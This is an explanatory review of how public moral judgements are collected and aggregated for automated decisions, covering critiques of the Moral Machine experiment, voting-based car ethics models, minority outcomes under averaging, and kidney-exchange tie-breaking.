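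The size of the effects also depends on the design. In the main data, young characters never faced a group of the same age. The researchers later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the results. They estimate that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. For age, a young group would be spared 74.5% of the time against an old group and 50% of the time against another young group, so the AMCE would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25. The effect of number would stay the same, while the effects of the traffic signal and the car's direction would grow. Because the effects would shift without any change in people's moral views, their ranking is a weak basis for deciding which of the nine attributes a car should consider first.

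### Who took part

The participants were a self-selected group who had heard of the website, had internet access and wanted to play. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

"The Moral Machine experiment" offers several replies to the objection that its sample is unrepresentative. One is that visitors to its website resemble the people who are likely to use self-driving cars first. This is a weak defence of a rule about who dies, because pedestrians of every age and income will encounter the cars. Another is that the results fit known cultural differences between countries, which would be odd if the answers were noise. This is a fair point, but a biased sample can also produce consistent patterns.

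The researchers also reweighted the American answers to match the census. If a sample were 70% men and the population 50%, for example, each man's answers would get a weight of 50/70, or 0.71, and each woman's a weight of 50/30, or 1.67. They did this for combinations of age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. Reweighting assumes that the women who played think like the women who did not, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be false.

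Bigman and Gray, two critics of the experiment, provide better evidence in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They gave simplified versions of the dilemmas to samples from the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. When participants had to choose between two groups, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. The experiment's unusual sample therefore does not seem to have distorted the results much, at least in those two countries. Nobody has shown the same for the countries with only a hundred or so volunteers.

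Even with a perfect sample from every country, researchers would have to choose how to combine the samples. In the published worldwide figures, countries with many visitors to the website, such as the United States, Russia and Germany, count for more. Weighting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting by population would let the largest countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider each option justifiable but open to criticism.

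### The missing option

Bigman and Gray's more damaging objection is to the question itself. A visitor who thought a car should ignore gender could not say so and had to choose whether it killed the men or the women.

In their first study, Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 2,352 people to one of two conditions. One group had to choose whom autonomous cars should save and whom they should kill, while the other could also choose to treat both sides equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women, but 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. About 80% of the second group also chose equal treatment for age. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

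Because participants were randomly assigned a version, the two groups presumably held similar views. So most people who would save the woman when forced to choose would prefer that the car ignore gender. These answers are consistent, because the forced question records people's second choice when the survey doesn't offer their first.

Awad and colleagues replied in the same journal, pointing out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. A survey designer could just as accurately have described equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this with a second study of 843 people, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose equal treatment on gender (92.6%),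 fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment had dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points from the first study on half of the questions. It lost its majority on jaywalking, where 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when they answered, which would have brought the AMCE close to zero. The arithmetic is correct. If 80% of visitors had ignored age and the rest had always spared the young, the AMCE would have been 0.20, far below 0.49. But that is a lot to expect of people who are looking at a picture of a child and an old man and have been told to pick one. Bigman and Gray's first study suggests that people who favour equal treatment still take age into account when equal treatment is not an option.

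The reply includes data that the original paper left out. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each attribute ought to matter, with the midpoint of each slider meaning equal treatment. Data from the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider showed clear preferences for humans, more lives, the young and lawful pedestrians. For gender, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians versus passengers, the most common slider position was equal treatment. The same was true of social status, although these visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues interpret this difference as a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

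On gender, fitness and status, both teams' evidence suggests that people mostly want the car to treat everyone alike when they can choose that option. The results still differ on age, with about 80% favouring equality in Bigman and Gray's first study and a clear tilt toward the young on the sliders. The sliders probably overstate the tilt because they started at an estimate based on each visitor's own forced choices, rather than at the midpoint. A visitor who had spared the young therefore had to drag the slider back to express a wish for equality. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed only visitors who had moved the slider in question, but a starting position can also influence people who move away from it. The wording of Bigman and Gray's first study pushed answers toward equality. The safest conclusion is that many people want cars to favour the young and many want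 them to ignore age, but neither method gives a reliable count. This matters for law because German ethics rules from 2017 prohibit distinctions by age.

"Treat them equally" is also an incomplete instruction, because the car still has to take some path. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. This rules out some reasons for choosing a path but doesn't determine which one the car should take. A car can be impartial by choosing at random, by alternating between staying and swerving, or by always staying on course.

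These rules lead to very different results. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it. Choosing at random gives each an even chance, while staying on course kills the woman every time, though not because she is a woman. If three people are on one side and one is on the other, choosing at random puts the three at the same risk as the one, which few people would accept. If a car is about to hit both a mother and her child and could save either by swerving, staying on course needlessly kills both. In that case, Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, so that the car first saves as many people as it can and then chooses at random between the mother and the child.

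They offered respondents three versions of the impartial option in dilemmas about age, status and gender. Impartiality was again the main preference, and more respondents wanted the car to achieve it by staying on course than by choosing at random. This is convenient for engineers, because a car can stay in its lane without detecting anyone's age or gender. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of 993 Americans likewise preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered who the people were.

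### Certain deaths

Every character in the Moral Machine's dilemmas was sure to die or sure to live, and the car identified each one with certainty. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic but say they had to assume it to keep the project manageable. Adding three levels of risk for each group would have increased the number of possible dilemmas from 26 million to about 230 million.

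That only partly explains the omission. A conjoint experiment does not need an answer for every combination, because its precision depends mostly on how many answers it collects for each level of an attribute. The standard error on the age effect was 0.0008, so the researchers had more precision than they needed. The website could also display uncertainty. In a separate mode, visitors designed their own dilemmas and could mark a character as injured, or use a question mark to show an unknown fate, but the published analysis does not use those dilemmas.

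Multiplying each person's importance by their chance of dying might seem to be a way to add the risks afterwards. Suppose a child has a 30% chance of dying if the car goes one way, and an old man has a 90% chance if it goes the other. If both lives count the same, the car should put the child at risk, because the expected number of deaths is 0.3 instead of 0.9. It should put the old man at risk only if the child's life counts for more than three times as much as his.

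The AMCE of 0.49 doesn't show how much more people value a child than an old man. It measures how often respondents spared the younger of two equally large groups when death was certain. Respondents could have produced the same figure whether they valued a child ten times as much as an old man or only slightly more. Some of the completely random dilemmas set one child against several old people, so a statistical model could use them to estimate how many old people a respondent would trade for a child. Applying that estimate to risks would still require assuming that people treat a one-in-three risk to a child as a third of a child's death, which the experiment didn't test.

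## A voting system trained on Moral Machine answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors to estimate how each visitor would trade one kind of victim against another. They then combined the estimates into a program that picks whom a car should hit. They argue that nobody has written down ethical principles that everyone accepts, so a machine has to rely on society's views instead. Because a car can't poll people during a crash, statistical models of the voters vote in their place, an approach researchers call virtual democracy.

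Noothigattu and colleagues meant the vote as a last resort, for cases where the car cannot avoid a crash and the law doesn't settle what the car should do.

### Learning one voter's weights

The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and how many there are in total. (A real car could not detect most of this.) Each voter has a weight for each number, and the score of an outcome is

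score(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃

Here x is the list of 23 numbers, and β, the voter's preference vector, is the list of weights. If a voter's weights are −5 for a child and −1 for an old man, an outcome that kills one child scores −5 and one that kills two old men scores −2, so this voter would rather the car hit the old men.

People do not always answer consistently. The model therefore adds random noise to each score and assumes that the voter picks the outcome with the higher total. Statisticians call this a random utility model. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller version, in which the noise follows a bell curve:

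P(voter picks x over z) = Φ(score(x) − score(z))

The function Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 3 gives 99.9%. The similar Bradley-Terry model uses the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), so a gap of 1 gives 73%.

To fit the model, a computer finds the weights that make the voter's answers most probable. It does this by maximising the sum of log Φ(score(chosen) − score(rejected)) over all of that voter's answers. Any local maximum of this sum is also a global maximum, so the computer can't get stuck on a worse solution, which makes it practical to repeat the calculation 1.3 million times.

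The weak point is how little data there is per person. Visitors gave about 14 answers each, which is not enough to determine 23 weights. Usually, many different sets of weights would fit all of a person's answers but predict different choices in the next dilemma. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few.

### Averaging the voters

Consulting 1.3 million models takes too long in an emergency, so the researchers merged them in advance by taking the mean:

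average vector = (vector of voter 1 + vector of voter 2 + … + vector of voter N) / N

In a dilemma, the car scores each available outcome with the average vector and picks the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within their model, no other single vector comes closer to the voters' mean scores.

Like an AMCE, the mean score can go against the majority. In this invented example, three voters consider a car that must hit either one child or two old men.

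| | Weight for a child | Weight for an old man | Score if the child dies | Score if the two old men die | Chance of choosing to hit the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | −5 | −1 | −5 | −2 | 0.1% |
| Each of the other two voters | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 84% |
| Average vector | −2.33 | −1 | −2.33 | −2 | 37% |

With the average vector, the car hits the two old men, although two of the three voters would rather it hit the child. If the three models voted separately, hitting the child would get 56% of the vote on average and win.

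One voter outweighs two here because that voter's weight for a child is so large. In a random utility model, large weights mean that a person's choices are very predictable, so averaging gives more influence to people whose answers are most consistent. This might be justified if those people cared more, but choosing between two buttons doesn't show whether someone feels strongly or is following a simple habit such as "always save the child". With only 14 answers, a person can also look perfectly consistent by luck.

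### Why the choice of voting rule drops out

The choice of voting rule can change which option wins. Suppose a car can go straight, left or right, and five people rank the three paths. Three rank straight first, left second and right last. The other two rank left first, right second and straight last.

If the path with the most first places wins, the car goes straight. Under the Borda count, the points system that the AMCE corresponds to, a first choice earns 2 points here, a second 1 and a last 0. Straight gets 6 points, left gets 7 and right gets 2, so the car goes left. If a parked van blocks the path on the right, only two paths remain, and straight beats left by 3 points to 2. Blocking the path on the right, which every voter ranked below left, has changed the car's choice from left to straight.

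Deciding by majority between each pair of paths has a different problem. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

- straight, left, right
- left, right, straight
- right, straight, left

Two of the three prefer straight to left, two prefer left to right, and two prefer right to straight. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever path the car takes, a majority would have preferred another one.

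Noothigattu and colleagues show that their system avoids both problems, using an idea they call swap-dominance. Take every ranking that puts straight above left, and compare it with the same ranking after those two paths trade places. If the original is at least as common as the swapped version every time, straight swap-dominates left. Here is an invented example with 100 voters:

| Ranking with straight above left | Voters | Same ranking with the two swapped | Voters |
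|---|---|---|---|
| straight, left, right | 30 | left, straight, right | 20 |
| straight, right, left | 15 | left, right, straight | 10 |
| right, straight, left | 15 | right, left, straight | 10 |

Straight does better than left in every comparison, so a reasonable voting rule would not choose left and reject straight. A rule is reasonable in this sense if it counts all voters equally, treats all paths alike, and never makes a path lose because a voter moved it up their ranking. Nearly all familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count.

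In the averaged model, every score gets the same amount of noise, so the outcome with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others. It is therefore a winner under all the reasonable rules, and the car only has to find the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that under the Borda count, removing a losing path never changes the winner in this model.

In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extend the result to other kinds of noise and to many more voting rules. They see this as useful to designers, who can justify a car's decision by citing the attractive properties of any of these rules.

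This justification is weaker than it looks, because the rules agree only as a result of all using rankings from one averaged model. That model gives each outcome a single score, so its rankings cannot contain a cycle. The voters' majority preferences may well form a cycle or conflict with the average, as in the example with the child. A relative of one of the two old men could fairly ask why the car ignored most of the voters. The virtues of the Borda count would not answer that question, because the averaging settled the outcome before any voting rule was applied.

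### What the accuracy figures measure

The paper's accuracy figures come from two kinds of test. One checks whether the program can learn voters' weights from their answers, and the other checks how much accuracy the averaging loses. The researchers ran the learning test only on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew.

| Test | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, simulated voters | 20 voters, 10 attributes, 5 outcomes, 30 answers each | 84.3% |
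| Learning, simulated voters | the same, with 100 answers each | 92.4% |
| Learning, simulated voters | 20 attributes, 30 answers each | 74.6% |
| Averaging, simulated voters | 10 attributes, 5 outcomes, true weights known | rises to 93.9% with more voters |
| Averaging, Moral Machine data | 3,000 dilemmas with 2 outcomes each | 98.2% |
| Averaging, Moral Machine data | 3,000 dilemmas with 10 outcomes each | 95.1% |

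The 98.2% is the share of dilemmas in which the average vector picks the same outcome as a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual voter models. It doesn't measure how often the program does what people want, because both methods rely on the same fitted models and can agree 100% of the time even if those models misrepresent the voters.

The simulation closest to the real data had 20 attributes and 30 answers per voter, and its accuracy was 74.6%. Moral Machine visitors gave half as many answers, and the program had to learn slightly more weights. But the simulation had only 20 voters, and random errors matter less when there are more voters. In the version with 10 attributes, doubling the voters to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* proves that the Borda count is robust to errors in predicted preferences, meaning that it will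 probably pick the same winner as it would from people's true preferences. Rules that always follow the majority between pairs of options are not robust in this way.

Noothigattu and colleagues likewise expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed visitors to cancel out. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but not for errors that everybody makes in the same direction. The Moral Machine did not let visitors ask for equal treatment, and having more visitors would not have corrected for that.

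A more convincing test is to predict real people's answers. Some of the same researchers later built a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, and many answered up to 100 questions. The models of these voters predicted their choices about 90% of the time. So the method can represent people well if they answer enough questions about something they know, but no one has asked a million people 100 questions each about car crashes.

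### How a 30% minority fares

Averaging can treat minorities badly even with perfect models of every voter. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population made up of a majority group and a minority group. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, and all vectors have length 1, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights.

With two attributes, the vectors are arrows on a sheet of paper. Say that an arrow pointing right means sparing the young over the old, and an arrow pointing up means sparing pedestrians over passengers. The majority, 70% of people, cares only about age, so its arrow is (1, 0). The minority cares only about pedestrians, so its arrow is (0, 1), at 90 degrees to the majority's. If both groups report honestly, the average is

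0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

This arrow is 23.2 degrees away from the majority's.

Feffer and colleagues assume that dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions. Two arrows then disagree on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The two groups disagree on 90/180, or half, of all dilemmas. The average disagrees with the majority on 23.2/180, or about 13%, and those are the disputes that the minority wins. As a share of all disputes, this is

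23.2 / 90 = 26%

The minority has 30% of the votes but wins only about 26% of the disputes.

If the minority cares somewhat about pedestrians but more about sparing the old, its arrow is (−0.87, 0.5), at 150 degrees to the majority's. The average is (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 13%, of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas in dispute | Share of disputes that the 30% minority wins |
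|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | just under 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

As the groups' preferences diverge, they disagree more often and the minority wins a smaller share of the disputes, because opposite preferences cancel. When the minority wants to spare the old, its votes on age shorten the majority's preference vector, but only its votes on pedestrians can change the vector's direction.

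These percentages are not forecasts for a real fleet, because people within real groups disagree with each other and the Moral Machine's dilemmas were not spread evenly in all directions. Honest averaging looks unfair only if 30% of the people should win 30% of the disputes, and that standard is open to question. Under a simple majority vote on each dilemma, the minority would win no disputes, so it does better under honest averaging.

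### When people misreport their preferences

Strategic voting means reporting false preferences to get a better result. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, covered in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, shows that no voting rule for three or more options can prevent this unless one voter decides everything or the rule involves chance.

Averaging makes it particularly easy for a majority. In the 90-degree case, the majority wants the average to point straight to the right, but the minority's votes tilt it upward. The majority can cancel the tilt by pretending to favour passengers and reporting (0.90, −0.43) instead of (1, 0):

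0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

The average now points exactly where the majority wanted, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 26% to zero. The minority cannot do the same, because with 30% of the votes it can turn the average by at most 25.4 degrees (the angle whose sine is 0.3/0.7) from whatever direction the majority reports.

Feffer and colleagues analyse this as a game. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each group chooses its report outright rather than at random, and neither could do better by changing only its own report. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match the majority's true preferences. If the average doesn't match them, the majority can do better by switching to that report. So in every pure-strategy equilibrium, the average matches the majority's true preferences and the majority wins every dispute.

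An equilibrium does not always exist. With a 30% minority, the angle between the groups must be less than 180 − 25.4 = 154.6 degrees for one to exist, and both worked cases meet this condition. With a 45% minority, the limit falls to about 125 degrees. Above the limit, one group always has a reason to change its report.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to lie, because no car was going to follow their answers. If a government announced that it would use the next survey to program every car in the country, some people would answer differently. In a survey of a million people, though, one person barely moves the average and has no reason to work out the ideal lie. Feffer and colleagues' argument that people would not have to coordinate, as long as each knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average, goes too far for a survey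 of that size. An organised campaign is a more realistic threat, because its members would need only an instruction such as "always save the passengers".

### Medians, lotteries and taking turns

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. In a coordinate-wise median, the collective weight for each attribute is the middle value among all voters' weights. No single voter can gain by lying, though a group acting together sometimes can. But in the model with two groups, the middle value always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everybody is honest. Taking the median of each attribute separately can also erase every voter's preferences. If three voters each care about a different attribute and give the other two a weight of zero, the median weight for all three attributes is zero, and every outcome gets the same score.

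Another option is to draw one voter at random and use that person's preferences for everyone, a method called randomised dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie has an effect only if the voter is drawn, and then it makes the car do something they don't want. The 30% minority can also expect to win 30% of disputes. But economists have called such lotteries "unattractive" because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn.

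For cars, the timing of the draw matters. A single draw for the whole fleet gives the minority a 30% chance of deciding every dispute and a 70% chance of deciding none. A new draw for each crash divides the decisions between the two groups, but two identical crashes can then end differently because different people were drawn. The draw will also eventually pick someone whose views almost everyone finds appalling.

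In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) propose voting rules that divide decisions proportionally among groups of voters without a lottery. Their basic requirement is that if 30% of voters agree on every decision, about 30% of the decisions should go their way. If seven of ten voters always want the car to go left and three always want it to go right, then in ten crashes the car would go left seven times and right three times. A car would need a rule that works without information about future decisions, and one of the proposed rules, Sequential Phragmén, does.

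Chandak and colleagues tested their voting rules on Moral Machine data by training one model for each country and giving each model a vote on new dilemmas. The resulting decisions satisfied the countries more equally than those of a single model trained on answers from all of them, except when the countries already agreed closely. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Taking turns works well for hiring, another of their examples, where a department can appoint a specialist in one field this year and in another the next. In a crash, taking turns means that whether a pedestrian lives may depend on which voters got their way in earlier crashes. The rule is fair to the voters, but the pedestrian may not be one of them and will reasonably object that the earlier crashes have nothing to do with this one.

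Feffer and colleagues do not think a better formula is enough. They recommend also giving people with conflicting values a chance to discuss those values, which Moral Machine doesn't offer because it only lets them choose between two options.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) train a driving program on human ratings without modelling each voter separately. The program takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision, and it can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for each and gradually shifting toward those with higher rewards.

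The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. Raters compared pairs of responses and said which was more ethically appropriate. A Bradley-Terry model turned their answers into a reward R for each response:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

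This learned reward made up 70% of the total, and fixed safety rules made up the other 30%.

Pooling the ratings in one model does not avoid the problem of aggregation. When raters disagree, the model's output falls somewhere between their judgements, and raters who judge more pairs have more influence. Stanford shows that a related method for training language models amounts to a Borda count under certain assumptions. Developers who pool ratings are therefore using something like a voting rule, whether or not they meant to.

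Mbrice and colleagues judged the program against a written codebook. The codebook's utilitarian version defines the correct action as the one that injures the fewest pedestrians. The program trained on human ratings chose that action in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It peaked at 90.3% when trained only on a reward the researchers had designed. The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the program learned ethics "as humans live it".

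The experiment can't support that conclusion because it had only two raters, both from a college population, and the researchers warn against generalising from them. The 90.3% must also come from a different measurement than the 42.5%, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.

The pattern of errors is suspicious too. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, but the program trained on ratings never did it. A program that always swerved left would have been right about half the time, better than 42.5%. A preference for inaction might explain why the program often stayed on course, but not why it swerved right but never left. A fault in the training explains the pattern at least as well. Mbrice and colleagues report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the program learned the raters' preference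 faithfully.

To check the training, the researchers ran a "Kantian" version in which the correct action was always to stay on course, and the program learned it. But a constant answer is about the easiest thing for a program to learn. A better check would replace the two raters with simulated ones who always prefer fewer casualties. If the program still scored 42.5%, the raters' moral views could not be the cause of that score.

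A test this small can show that the parts of such a system can be run together. It also shows that a program trained on ratings can end up far from the rule its designers intended, which Mbrice and colleagues could detect only because they had written the rule down. It provides almost no evidence about what people in general want a car to do.

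## Kidney exchange: public judgements used to break ties

A person with kidney failure may have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but is not a medical match. A kidney exchange lets these patient-donor pairs swap donors. If the donor in pair 1 matches the patient in pair 2, and the donor in pair 2 matches the patient in pair 1, both patients can have a transplant. Exchanges use software to find these swaps, and sometimes a kidney could equally well go to either of two patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's moral judgements to choose between them. They built the judgements into the kind of program that real exchanges run, but tested the modified program only in simulation.

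### Cycles, chains and ties

A swap can involve more than two pairs in a cycle. For example, donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 gives to patient 3, and donor 3 gives to patient 1. Surgeons have to perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. A chain starts with a donor who has no paired patient and gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's donor then gives to the next patient, and so on.

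Nobody can donate twice, so the cycles and chains must not overlap. The software searches for the non-overlapping set that produces the most transplants, or the highest total weight if the exchange weights some transplants more than others.

Several sets of swaps may tie for best. Suppose patient 1 has blood group A and a donor with group B, while patients 2 and 3 both have group B and donors with group A. Pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or with pair 3. Two patients get kidneys either way, and an arbitrary detail of the software determines who misses out. Since there are only four main blood groups, an exchange will often contain several pairs that could fill the same place in a swap.

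### Eight patients and 289 respondents

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The split was 53 to 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 to 9 for other health problems. Having dependents came fourth, at 18 to 5, and the researchers kept only the top three. Support for age is probably inflated, because the instructions mentioned it as an example.

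Unlike Moral Machine visitors, respondents in this step could say that an attribute should not count. Most said race should not count, for instance, and the researchers left it out.

With two values for each attribute, there are eight possible patients. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs of these patients and chose who should get the only kidney. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the 8,092 answers into a score p for each patient. Under the model, a respondent picks patient i over patient j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

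| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Share of contests won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
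| 70 | 5 a day | none | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that people will choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank 60% of the time (0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070)).

Like an AMCE, the scores don't measure the value of a life. The top score is more than four times the second, but Freedman and colleagues caution that this doesn't make saving the top-scoring patient four times as important as saving the second.

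### A small exchange worked by hand

The adapted program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. Then it searches all the sets of transplants that reach this number for the one with the highest total score. The program doesn't let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because the survey didn't ask anyone to weigh one patient against two.

Here is an invented exchange with five pairs. Pair 1 has compatible blood groups but needs a swap because the patient has antibodies against the donor's tissue.

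| Pair | Patient's blood group | Donor's blood group | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O | 0.070 |
| 2 | O | A | 1.000 |
| 3 | A | AB | 0.003 |
| 4 | O | B | 0.236 |
| 5 | B | AB | 0.103 |

Group O donors can give to anyone, A to A or AB, B to B or AB, and AB only to AB. Patients 2 and 4 therefore need donor 1's kidney, and donors 3 and 5 can give only to patient 1. Every cycle must include pair 1, so only one can go ahead. The longest cycles are 1→2→3→1 and 1→4→5→1, with three transplants each.

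The first cycle has a total score of 0.070 + 1.000 + 0.003 = 1.073, and the second has 0.070 + 0.236 + 0.103 = 0.409, so the program picks the first. Because patient 2's score is so high, patient 3, who is 70, drank heavily and has had cancer, gets a kidney ahead of two patients whom the public ranked much higher.

Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores, falling in steps of 0.001 from 1 for the top patient to 0.993 for the bottom one. With these, patients 2 and 3 add up to 1.993 and patients 4 and 5 to 1.997, so the second cycle is chosen. Different people get the kidneys even though the public's ranking is the same. In the researchers' simulations, the two sets of scores produced very similar results overall, but the choice between them can still decide whether a patient such as patient 4 gets a kidney.

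### The effect on patients

The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching with each version of the program. Pairs joined and left the pool, and half of all matches fell through, as many do in practice. Both versions found matches for about 62% of pairs. The ordinary version matched all eight kinds of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the highest-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked.

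Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has blood type AB, or both. Other pairs did about equally well under both versions.

The effects of a tie-breaker based on patient profiles can add up, because a patient who misses out today stays in the pool with the same profile and will tend to lose the next tie as well. If the software broke ties at random, losing one tie would not make a patient more likely to lose the next.

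### Why this is easier than on the road

A hospital knows its patients' ages and diagnoses, while a car would have to guess them from camera images. The hospital is less certain how much its patients drink, because doctors depend partly on what patients tell them, and patients would have a reason to understate their drinking if it counted against them.

A kidney exchange also has time for doctors to check a proposed match before anyone operates, and they already reject some. Freedman and colleagues point out that a self-driving car needs a computer to decide because a crash takes a split second, while an exchange needs one because there are too many combinations for people to search.

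Kidney exchange also has an authority that sets the rules. In the United States, a committee of the national exchange decides which transplants get extra weight. When Freedman and colleagues wrote, its policy considered factors such as whether a patient had previously donated an organ. The researchers describe such weights as often opaque and ad hoc. An authority that wanted to use public judgements would only have to change numbers it already controls, and could simulate the consequences first.

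### Penalising patients for drinking

None of this shows that the scores are right. Heavy drinking cuts a healthy 30-year-old's score from 1.000 to 0.103, and the survey did not collect respondents' reasons.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about similar choices. Some worried that a patient who drank would not take care of the new kidney. Others held patients responsible if they had ignored warnings. Some thought past drinking should not count, or wanted to know whether the patient had been treated for addiction.

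The first two groups would give the same answer in a survey, but their reasons support different rules. Worry about the new kidney supports a medical assessment of how the patient is likely to behave. Freedman and colleagues note that drinking after diagnosis already disqualifies patients from the waiting list, which deals with part of that worry. Holding patients responsible is closer to punishment. This has some appeal because somebody has to go without and many people think responsibility should matter. But an authority would have to defend lowering people's chances of a transplant to punish them for legal behaviour, some of it due to addiction. A score of 0.103 combines both reasons, so the authority can't accept one and reject the other.

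A simpler problem with the cancer penalty is that lay respondents probably don't know how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They want medical experts to advise whoever sets the priorities, and patients, donors and surgeons to take part.

### Respondents who would rather flip a coin

The survey also required a choice every time. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient. The other group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%). On one question, 54 of the 60 people who had to pick chose the same patient, but 35 of the 62 in the other group chose to flip the coin.

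Ignoring the coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, does not reproduce the results from people who had to choose. In that group, the more popular patients got 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin, they got 89% if the flips are ignored and 77% if each is split between the two patients.

The same patient was ahead in both groups on all 15 questions, so a ranking based on either group would favour the same people. But a ranking always puts one patient first, even when people would rather not choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. Bigman and Gray found a similar shift on gender. The difference in drinking was much larger in the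 survey by Freedman and colleagues, one drink a month against five a day, and the example from McElfresh and colleagues doesn't show that people would want a coin flip there too.

People can choose to flip a coin for different reasons. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 random pairs of patients each, and analysed the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once. They fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. A model in which people flip when the patients seem too similar did best for 29 people, and one in which they flip when both patients have strong claims did best for 22. The standard model of noisy choice did best for only five. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, did best for 30. These counts are rough because each half had only 20 answers and the differences between the models were small.

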